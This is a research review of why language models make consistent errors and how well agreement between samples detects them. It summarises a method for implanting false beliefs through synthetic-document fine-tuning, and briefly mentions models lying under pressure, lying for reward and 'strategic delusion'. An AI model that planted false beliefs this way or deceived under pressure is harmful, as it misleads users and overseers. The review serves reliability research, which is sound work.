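### False facts added by further training

Researchers can create a stable error on purpose, which gives a controlled test of whether text alone is enough to produce one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their most effective method, synthetic document fine-tuning, works as follows:

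1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false fact is true.
2. Have a language model write about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages.
3. Mix them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. Continue training an existing model on the mixture.

The original model is available for comparison, so any new belief must come from the added training. "Belief" here means that the model acts as if the statement were true.

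Slocum and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 24 false facts. The trained models usually applied a false fact in tasks that depended on it without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the beliefs also survived direct challenge. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and asking it to reason from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly. Models often kept their position through four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. When the researchers put the false fact in a prompt instead of training the model on it, the model used the fact in its work but often abandoned it when challenged.

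The researchers also tried different ways of making another model, Qwen3-32B, reason longer about six implanted facts, using up to about 1,200 tokens, but none consistently reduced its belief in them. In one response about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

Implausible false statements were harder to implant in models. Researchers taught one model that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it follows an inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. A model can therefore repeat an error consistently on one kind of question but avoid it on another.

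The experiment shows that enough consistent text can make a model settle on a falsehood and maintain it when challenged. Few real falsehoods have tens of thousands of varied documents supporting them and none opposing them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident. Slocum and colleagues measured how many clear answers to a set of questions matched the false fact, which is close to, but not the same as, measuring agreement between samples.

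A model can also learn to accept false facts in general. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. They then put a false fact that had not appeared in training in the tag and sampled answers to simple questions at a temperature of 1. The share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning its source rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% after training with 10,000. When users pushed back, the model gave up these facts more easily than models trained on one particular fact did.

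### Reasoning that narrows the wrong answers

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but it could also make their remaining errors more alike. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle the question, because the two usually differ in training data and size as well. Asaad Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* avoids this problem by using Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, in which reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

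The study covers 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain maths problems with open-ended answers. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has questions on many subjects with up to ten. Althoubi took eight samples per problem, at a temperature of 0.6, from each of four Qwen3 setups (two sizes, each with reasoning on and off) and four other models, for a total of 74,944 samples.

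The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If a problem has n wrong answers and nₐ of them are answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, with four giving one answer and two giving another. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of wrong answers. The group of four contains 4 × 3 = 12 matching pairs and the group of two contains 2 × 1 = 2, so C is 14/30, or about 0.47. C would be 1 if all six answers were the same and 0 if all six were different. Althoubi averaged C over every problem with at least two wrong samples.

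| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Problems with under half the samples right, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | 31.4% → 4.8% |
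| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 21.4% → 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. Four of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, so the case for an effect depends on the consistent direction. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would rise about once in a thousand times. They are not fully independent, because the same two models supply all ten.

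A model that reasons gets fewer problems wrong, and its remaining errors may be on problems where one false answer is especially likely. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems to use. The index rose in all nine others, by a median of 0.124, so most of the effect remained.

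The last column of the table shows the offsetting benefit. With reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. A majority vote can easily choose a wrong answer on such problems. The two effects roughly cancelled out for voting. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors, both for the models that reasoned and for those that didn't. Reasoning leaves fewer errors, but disagreement between samples is less likely to reveal those that remain.

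The switch shows that reasoning causes the concentration, but not how. The model may commit to an answer early. Slocum and colleagues observed that Qwen3-32B rarely reversed its initial view on an implanted fact later in its reasoning. Making models larger does not seem to help. Althoubi cites work by Tan and colleagues (2025) in which stable errors were no rarer in larger models.

### Prompts that draw out a confident error

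Models sometimes give a confident wrong answer to a question that they answer correctly elsewhere. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. To check that a model could reliably answer a question, they asked the plain question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They kept only the questions that the model consistently got right.

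They then asked the same questions after one of two introductions. In the "Child" setting, someone with a big school project asks for help with the tricky parts. In the "Alice-Bob" setting, two students are taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass, and the text contains a few deliberate mistakes. Most answers stayed correct. With the Child introduction, for example, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B got 13,566 questions from the Natural Questions dataset right and 2,767 wrong. In one of the wrong answers, it named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, with a probability of 0.99. It had previously answered Scholastic.

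Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most likely tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors fell on the "certain" side. Not all of these errors were stable. For the base version of Mistral, the threshold was a token probability of only 0.5, so the model could still give other answers often. The instruction-tuned version was more confident, and about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

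Any threshold will let some errors through, so the researchers checked whether the same questions produced confident errors in both settings. They measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets of confident errors divided by the number in either set. When certainty was measured by token probability, the overlap was between 18% and 36%, depending on the model and the questions. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 3% to 13%. The least certain errors overlapped by 10% to 29%, which was also more than chance would predict but always less than the confident ones. Confident errors therefore depend partly on the question, though most did not appear in both settings.

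Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct. In one of the six examples the study prints, a model gave "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area. That is the correct term, but the answer key has "biodiversity". In another, a model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 remake, but the key lists only June Lockhart. A confident answer that differs from the key could also be right, so the estimate of 10% to 40% may be too high.

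The study excludes cases where training text or implanted facts have made a falsehood the model's real answer. A question repeated after the Child introduction may get the same false answer every time, but asking it without the introduction would get the right one. If the model learned the falsehood in training, both versions of the question may get the same false answer.

### Separating the causes

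All of these causes can give a model a strong preference for one wrong answer to a particular question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* estimates how much of a model's agreement on wrong answers these preferences explain. The researchers had several batches of answers from the same model for some questions. When the most common answer in one batch was wrong, they used the question's other batches to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then simulated independent samples with those frequencies. For example, if the leading answer had 80% of the votes in the real batches and 72% in the simulated ones, the preferences would explain 90% of the agreement.

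For three GPT-4.1 models, preferences explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open models, they explained nearly all of it on both benchmarks. The gap may come from differences in prompting. The GPT-4.1 answers came from 53 people on a university course who each wrote their own prompts, while the open models all received the same prompt. If the wording changes which wrong answer a model prefers, answers within a batch will agree more than an average over other batches predicts. A simulation that let preferences vary between batches more than accounted for the remaining agreement on AIME.

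This method separates preferences from other sources of agreement, but it doesn't show where a preference came from. Finding the source requires changing one possible cause while keeping the others fixed. Researchers have done this for implanted facts, reasoning, prompt wording and, in small models, misleading correlations and consistently false text. The evidence about misconceptions and outdated facts in existing models is less direct. When a model repeats a popular myth or names a former governor, the source is fairly obvious, but nobody retrained those models without the relevant text to check. None of these studies measures what share of the stable errors in everyday use comes from each cause.

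## How well does agreement separate true answers from false ones?

Checking for agreement catches most errors that vary from sample to sample, but few that stay the same. The mix of these errors depends on the model and the questions, so researchers have to measure how well agreement works in each case. They usually report an AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Results in favour of agreement

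Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, their measure of how widely sampled answers vary in meaning, on all 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and maths word problems. The models answered in full sentences with no reference text, and each score used ten samples.

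| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Probe on the model's final internal state | 0.687 |

Naive entropy treats every wording as a separate answer. Entropy calculated after grouping answers by meaning ranked about ten more pairs correctly out of every hundred, and its average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for each model family and size.

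Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer as an error, including stable errors, which their method, semantic entropy, is not meant to catch. The probe could in principle learn to detect both stable and arbitrary errors, but it did worse than semantic entropy. They infer from this that arbitrary errors, or confabulations, were a main category of error at the time. This inference is weak, because a poorly trained probe would do worse than semantic entropy even if stable errors were common.

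The AUROC is a better reason to accept their conclusion. A stable error has an entropy of 0, so at best it ties with a right answer, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. Even if semantic entropy ranked every scattered error perfectly, at least 58% of errors, averaged over the 30 combinations, must have been scattered to produce the average AUROC of 0.79.

### Three versions of the "consistency hypothesis"

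Agreement methods assume that right answers resemble each other and wrong ones don't. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, split this assumption into three statements and tested each:

- **Sim-Correct:** right answers resemble other right answers more than wrong answers resemble right ones.
- **Sim-Separate:** right answers resemble each other more than wrong answers resemble each other.
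- **Sim-Any:** right answers resemble the other samples, whether right or wrong, more than wrong answers do.

Only Sim-Any is directly useful to someone who doesn't already know which answers are right.

The three treat a stable error very differently, as a small example shows. Suppose similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The samples for question A are three identical right answers and two wrong ones that differ from each other. The samples for question B are five identical wrong answers.

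| Statement | Question A: average similarity, right against wrong | A and B together |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | 1 against 0 | 1 against 0 |
| Sim-Separate | 1 against 0 | 1 against 0.91 |
| Sim-Any | 0.5 against 0 | 0.5 against 0.71 |

Adding question B makes Sim-Any false. It has no effect on Sim-Correct, because question B has no right answers to compare anything with.

Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets: three of question answering, two of news summaries, and three in which a model turns a question into a database query. They drew 30 samples per item and measured the similarity of each pair, mostly by dividing the number of words the two texts share by the number that appear in either. They then randomly split each dataset into groups, pooled the similarities within each group and ran a t-test on the difference between the two averages. They used the share of groups with a significant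 difference to measure how far the hypothesis held.

All three statements held on average in all eight datasets, with the largest difference for Sim-Correct. That difference is weak support for agreement methods, because a question that a model always gets wrong can't count against Sim-Correct. Stable errors do count against the other two statements, so scattered errors must have outweighed them in these datasets. The t-tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat the 435 pairs from 30 samples as independent.

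The researchers drew five samples at each of six temperatures, from 0.25 to 1.5. Mixing temperatures made answers more varied, and agreement then separated correct answers from wrong ones more clearly. On two of the three database-query datasets, this separation was weaker for a model that had received extra training on the task than for one that had only seen examples in its prompt. The researchers suggest that wrong answers may vary less after such training.

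Average similarity to the other samples also worked well as a confidence score. Its best version reached an AUROC of 0.85 on questions about a passage the model could read, 0.80 on trivia and 0.76 on database queries, compared with 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 for average token probability.

### Testing stable errors separately

A single AUROC for all errors doesn't show which ones a method misses. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the errors first:

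1. Take the model's greedy answer to each question and have a language model compare it with the reference answer.
2. For each wrong answer, draw 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5.
3. Call the error stable if all 15 samples mean the same as the greedy answer, and scattered if any of them differs.

This is a strict test. A wrong answer that the model gives with 90% probability would pass only about 21% of the time, so the scattered group also contains errors that the model repeats most of the time.

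The researchers then built two test sets for each model, one with only stable errors and the other with only scattered ones. The sets had equal numbers of wrong answers and equal numbers of right ones, so that a probe had the same amount of training data in both. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Method | Scattered errors | Stable errors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
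| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.421 |
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.187 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.137 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.133 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.908 | 0.729 | 0.179 |

The pattern was similar across four models and two datasets. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on scattered errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on stable ones.

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of a stable error, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree and then scored them by agreement. This also explains how the AUROC can fall below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. If every stable error has an entropy of 0, it ties with the right answers that also have an entropy of 0 and is ranked as less likely to be wrong than any right answer whose samples vary. If a share u of the right answers vary,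 the AUROC is 0.5 − u/2. An AUROC of 0.461 would mean that about 8% of the right answers varied. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, so some stable errors must have had an entropy above 0, perhaps because the scoring used a fresh set of samples.

The other rows of the table are more informative, because those methods don't fail on stable errors by definition. P(True) and the probes lost accuracy on stable errors but stayed well above 0.5. Stable errors therefore look more like right answers than other errors do on several measures of certainty, though they are not identical to right answers.

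Tan and colleagues also counted scattered and stable errors in nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, but the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore more accurate, but a bigger share of its errors are ones that agreement can't detect.

A second model can help detect some stable errors. Llama 3.1 70B made the same stable error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made one. Tan and colleagues used this by showing the question and answer to a second model, training a probe on its activations, and combining that probe's score with the score from a probe on the original model. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this raised the AUROC on stable errors from 0.792 to 0.866. The average across all eight combinations of model and dataset rose from 0.81 to 0.86.

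Some of this gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than its different mistakes. When Qwen 2.5 72B checked answers from the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, the best blend gave no weight to the smaller model's probe. But even a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score, from 0.825 to 0.845, so size can't explain the whole gain.

### How the mix of errors determines the score

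The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the scores for each kind of error. If a share s of the errors are stable, then

AUROC = s × (AUROC on stable errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on scattered errors)

This holds exactly when both kinds of error face the same set of right answers. Using the two figures for Llama 3.1 8B as an illustration, semantic entropy would score as follows:

| Share of errors that are stable | Overall AUROC |
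|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 |
| 25% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.46 |

So a method can score well on one benchmark and no better than guessing on another, even if its performance on each kind of error stays the same. With these figures, the AUROC falls below 0.5 once about 91% of errors are stable. Researchers therefore can't assume that an AUROC from one set of questions will hold for another unless the mix of errors is similar.

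### Benchmarks with different mixes

*Rethinking Hallucinations* shows how much the mix can differ between benchmarks with similar accuracy. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi changed the prompt instead of drawing new samples. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, they shuffled the worked examples before each question. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they shuffled the answer options. On Wiki-FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, they used automatic paraphrases. They tested 16 models from six families, none newer than Llama 3. All the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answer was the option with the highest probability after adjusting for length.

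An answer counted as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same choice at least 80% of the time. This is related to agreement between samples, but an answer may stay the same across repeated samples of one prompt and still change when the options are reordered.

Models scored roughly 25% to 30% on both TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, but most of their errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while a much larger share on Med-HALT were scattered. This is consistent with models having learned common myths but often guessing about medicine. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right under every ordering of the options, but it changed its answer at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was about equally accurate but changed its answer on only 31%.

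One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B gave different answers when the order of the answer options changed, while the Instruct version consistently chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An agreement check could flag only the first model's error.

Ganesh and colleagues then asked what four detection scores actually track. The scores were perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to the model), entropy, a measure based on internal states, and an adaptation of SelfCheckGPT, the method that compares extra samples. For each model, they averaged a score over its right answers and over its wrong ones, which gave 16 pairs of averages, and tested whether the two differed. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. The table counts the scores with a significant difference, at the usual 5% level:

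| Benchmark | Right and wrong answers differ | Stable and unstable answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The results suggest that the scores track how stable a model's answers are, and track correctness only where stable answers tend to be correct. Half of the tests for correctness were significant overall, and all the significant ones were on the two benchmarks with more scattered errors. The paper's conclusion that the methods detect consistency and not correctness therefore fits the TruthfulQA results better than the results as a whole.

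The researchers add that averaging flattens the distribution of scores, so the methods may predict errors better than these tests suggest. A small p-value shows that the averages differ fairly consistently across models, but not how far apart they are or how well a score would rank two individual answers.

### Newer models

Results from 2026 suggest that agreement has become less useful on several kinds of question. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 detection methods on seven datasets, with answers from GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. On four of the seven datasets, its score was within 0.02 of what guessing would achieve.

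When all the samples behind a wrong answer fall into one cluster, semantic entropy is 0. In the same study, this happened for 39% of the wrong answers on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and for 99% on a set of invented financial summaries. The other datasets fell in between.

Not all of these are stable errors, because the software may have merged answers that differ. Pawar and colleagues put answers in the same cluster if their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, were similar enough. Two summaries that differ in one figure can share a cluster, even though at least one must be wrong. Von Neumann entropy uses the same similarities without sorting answers into clusters. On the financial summaries, it scored 0.750 with GPT-5.4, while standard semantic entropy scored 0.492. On a task of reading handwritten cheques, the scores were 0.774 and 0.500. Answers placed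 in the same cluster must therefore have differed.

The finer measure reached only 0.538 on another dataset, which covered finance and law, and 0.549 on a reading comprehension dataset. Wrong answers probably varied less on these two datasets, though embeddings could also miss a difference between answers, such as a changed date.

When all the samples agreed, forming a single cluster, token probabilities still helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In these cases, the median wrong answer had higher token-based uncertainty than the median right answer on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had lower uncertainty than the median right answer.

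*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines the answers a model is surest of and reports that more than 68% of one group of confident errors persisted through ten new samples. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement scored 0.535 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The spread of probability over all possible next tokens scored higher, at 0.686 and 0.732 respectively. Restricting the test to confident answers removes most scattered errors, so a low score for agreement is expected here too.

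A strong model makes few errors on the LSAT, the admission exam for US law schools, so checking whether its samples agree can catch only a few. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 75 of 77 questions right both on its first attempt and by majority vote over five samples. A much weaker model with 7 billion parameters got 52% right. Its five samples were unanimous on only 22% of the questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5, and voting improved its accuracy by about four points. Voting also helped one strong model, Claude Opus 4, raising its score from 72 right answers to 74.

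*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports a rate of consistent but wrong answers of about 5% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 under plain resampling. With reworded questions, the rates were 5.3% and 6.4%, respectively. These rates alone aren't enough to determine how well agreement would separate true answers from false ones, since that also depends on how often the models gave inconsistent wrong answers.

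Training models to reason before answering may be one cause of the shift, since Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that it makes wrong answers match more often. But agreement can work well for some models. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small models on 200 trivia questions, and semantic entropy scored 0.892 for Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.691 for Llama 3.2 3B. The models got only 5 and 12 questions right, so the estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for Llama runs from 0.50 to 0.86.

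### High agreement on hard questions

People often set a threshold and trust any answer that most samples share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines how often such answers are right, using the GPT-4.1 answers from a university course described earlier. The course participants drew 265,000 samples, 50 at a time, from three sizes of the model on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond and the maths problems of AIME.

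Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was right. The correlation, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated, was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt style and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. These values are stronger than they look, because each answer is either right or wrong, and so the correlation can't exceed about 0.87 even if agreement separates the two perfectly. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, which reanalyses the same data, gives AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85.

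The weakest result on GPQA came from the full-size GPT-4.1. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, but 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong (95% interval 40% to 56%). Its majority answers were right 48% of the time overall, so keeping only those with high agreement raised accuracy by four points, to 52%. Agreement helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Keeping only its high-agreement answers, which were 59% of the total, raised accuracy from 58% to 72%.

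Some of the agreement on GPQA came from a bias toward certain option letters rather than from knowledge. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. Its most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. Both tested models tended to avoid option D, which makes a model agree with itself more often for reasons unrelated to science.

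The dataset has other limits besides the different prompts. The participants may have shared code, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. The answer key may also be wrong for some GPQA questions, which would make a correct model look consistently wrong. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded model versions. Full-size GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini, 89% against 82% on average, and both got 48% right. But the sample was too small to confirm that agreement was a worse guide to correctness for the larger model.

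A similar pattern appeared in three Claude models, which were sampled ten times on each of the 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, 94%, but got only 58% right, compared with 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Opus and 20% for Sonnet. With so few questions, the accuracy difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

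When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. The rate expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter, is 27% to 38%. The 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found is not directly comparable, because it also counts questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently, and their questions had many possible wrong answers instead of three.

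Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the same data, Ding stopped sampling once the answers reached a consensus, which used an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Stopping early only requires predicting the answers in the remaining samples, which agreement measures directly.

### Are more consistent models more accurate?

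All the results so far are about whether agreement can separate one model's right answers from its wrong ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared different models and found that the more consistent ones made more mistakes. Their medical test covered ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

They measure consistency by asking a model to produce something with a given property and then asking the same model whether the result has that property, not by checking agreement between samples. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers its own question. Each of the 12 tests is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency.

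The study measured mistakes by how often each model reproduced doctor-confirmed errors from a collection of realistic clinical cases. It linked the two measures through medical concepts such as triage, which gave 440 model-concept pairs. It also controlled for each model's accuracy on standard medical exam questions.

More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. An increase of 0.1 in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake (p = 0.036, after adjusting for the correlation between results from the same model). Within each model, the same increase was associated with only 1.5% higher odds (p = 0.66), so knowing which concepts a model handled consistently did not help predict where it would make mistakes.

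The evidence comes mainly from differences between ten models, even though the analysis has 440 rows. With ten independent points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and these ten are not fully independent. Four come from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google, and models from the same company probably share data and training methods, either of which could affect both consistency and mistakes.

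The association was also substantially weaker without one of the 12 tests. In that test, the model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could score as consistent on some of the tests and also overlook missing safety advice in a clinical case. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that separating this tendency from real consistency needs more work.

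A correlation of this kind can be a reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, at least for medical tasks like these. It can't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes, and it doesn't help a doctor who already uses one of the ten models decide which of its answers to check.

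## What must "factual" mean for an uncertainty-based method?

Suppose a developer calls a model's answer "factual" whenever ten samples agree. If the model says every time that 3691 is not prime, that answer counts as factual, even though 3691 is prime. The developer's detector can never be wrong, because it measures agreement and "factual" is defined as agreement, but it gives users no information about whether 3691 is prime.

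Hardly anyone states this definition, but it is easy to adopt without noticing. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how researchers usually set a threshold on a model's uncertainty and flag every answer above it as a hallucination, the field's term for false or made-up output. The survey justifies this with evidence that models tend to give plausible but false answers when they are uncertain. That evidence is a reason to distrust uncertain answers, but trusting certain ones would require a separate finding that models rarely state falsehoods with certainty.

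Anyone who uses an uncertainty-based method to make claims about facts needs a standard for "factual" other than certainty. Researchers have proposed several standards, and the same answer can count as factual under one but not another.

### Truth and sources

The most obvious standard is truth about the world. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes truthfulness standards for AI systems, adopts a minimal account of truth, under which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This avoids philosophical disputes about what truth is, but it gives no procedure for checking a statement. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a procedure. It describes factuality as a model's ability to produce content consistent with world knowledge and grounded in reliable sources, such as dictionaries, Wikipedia or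 textbooks.

*FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long texts, replaces global truth with support from one named source. It splits a text y into short claims, picks a source C, and computes

f(y) = (claims in y that C supports) / (all claims in y)

Judging claims against a named source makes the verdicts easier to check, but "factual" then means "supported by that source." If the source is Wikipedia, true claims it omits count as unsupported, and false claims it contains count as supported. The score also doesn't penalize a model for leaving out facts, so a model can raise its score by saying less.

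Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition of hallucination relies on some reference like this, often without stating it. Suppose a prompt says "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge might call it correct.

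Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to specify a reference world, which part of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown. The researchers accept that nobody has a complete reference world for open-ended questions. In practice, an evaluator tests whether answers agree with a limited source from a particular date, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia.

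### Fidelity to the training data

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, defines factuality as correctness according to an outside authority, and hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or its prompt.

In one example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place. A model whose training text ended in September 2023 answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021. This answer became false with the Paris Games of 2024, but it isn't a hallucination by their definition, because it agrees with the training data. In another example, the prompt includes a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where the document says they were held. The answer "Paris" is true, but by the same definition it is a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

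Bang and colleagues separate the two problems because they need different remedies. A model that declines questions it has no information about will hallucinate less, but it won't know any more. Giving it current documents can correct an outdated answer.

Bang and colleagues don't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a common myth passes. This standard is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. They work around this by asking questions based on Wikipedia, which they assume is in the training data of most advanced models. They also ask about things that don't exist, which no training text could describe.

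### Belief and honesty

A model could also count as reliable if it says what it believes. Evans and colleagues distinguish this from saying what is true. For every statement S, they define

- truthful: states(S) ⇒ S is true
- honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ S is true

An honest system states only what it believes, so its statements are true if its beliefs are. If it has a false belief, it will sincerely state a falsehood. A model that consistently repeats an error it learned from its training text may be doing this.

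Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness over honesty as a standard, partly because testing honesty requires knowing what a system believes. They also point out that if training rewards a system both for honesty and for saying something false, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion".

"Truthful AI" accepts that no system will avoid every falsehood. It proposes a rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The Tokyo answer is false whatever the model knew, but whether it is negligent depends on the information available to the model, including whether it could search the web.

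*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a neutral prompt to elicit a model's belief and another prompt to pressure the model to say something different. It measures honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the known facts. It also checks that the model holds the belief consistently, since agreement is evidence of what the model believes. Repeating only the pressure prompt would not be enough to establish the belief, because the model could tell the same lie every time.

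Certainty would be a better guide to truth if models rarely held false beliefs. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a false belief. The hypothesis covers ordinary trivia, not questions built around misconceptions. Made-up answers tend to vary between samples, so if the hypothesis holds, checking whether samples agree should catch most errors on ordinary trivia. Tan and colleagues later found that stable errors made up a growing share of errors as models got larger, which makes this less safe to assume.

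### Arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues chose a narrower target for semantic entropy: confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. They explicitly exclude several other kinds of false statement:

- errors a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong, as with common misconceptions
- "lies" in pursuit of a reward
- systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation

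They argue that these have different causes from confabulations, despite similar symptoms, and that grouping them all as hallucinations is unhelpful. They state that their method "does not guarantee factuality".

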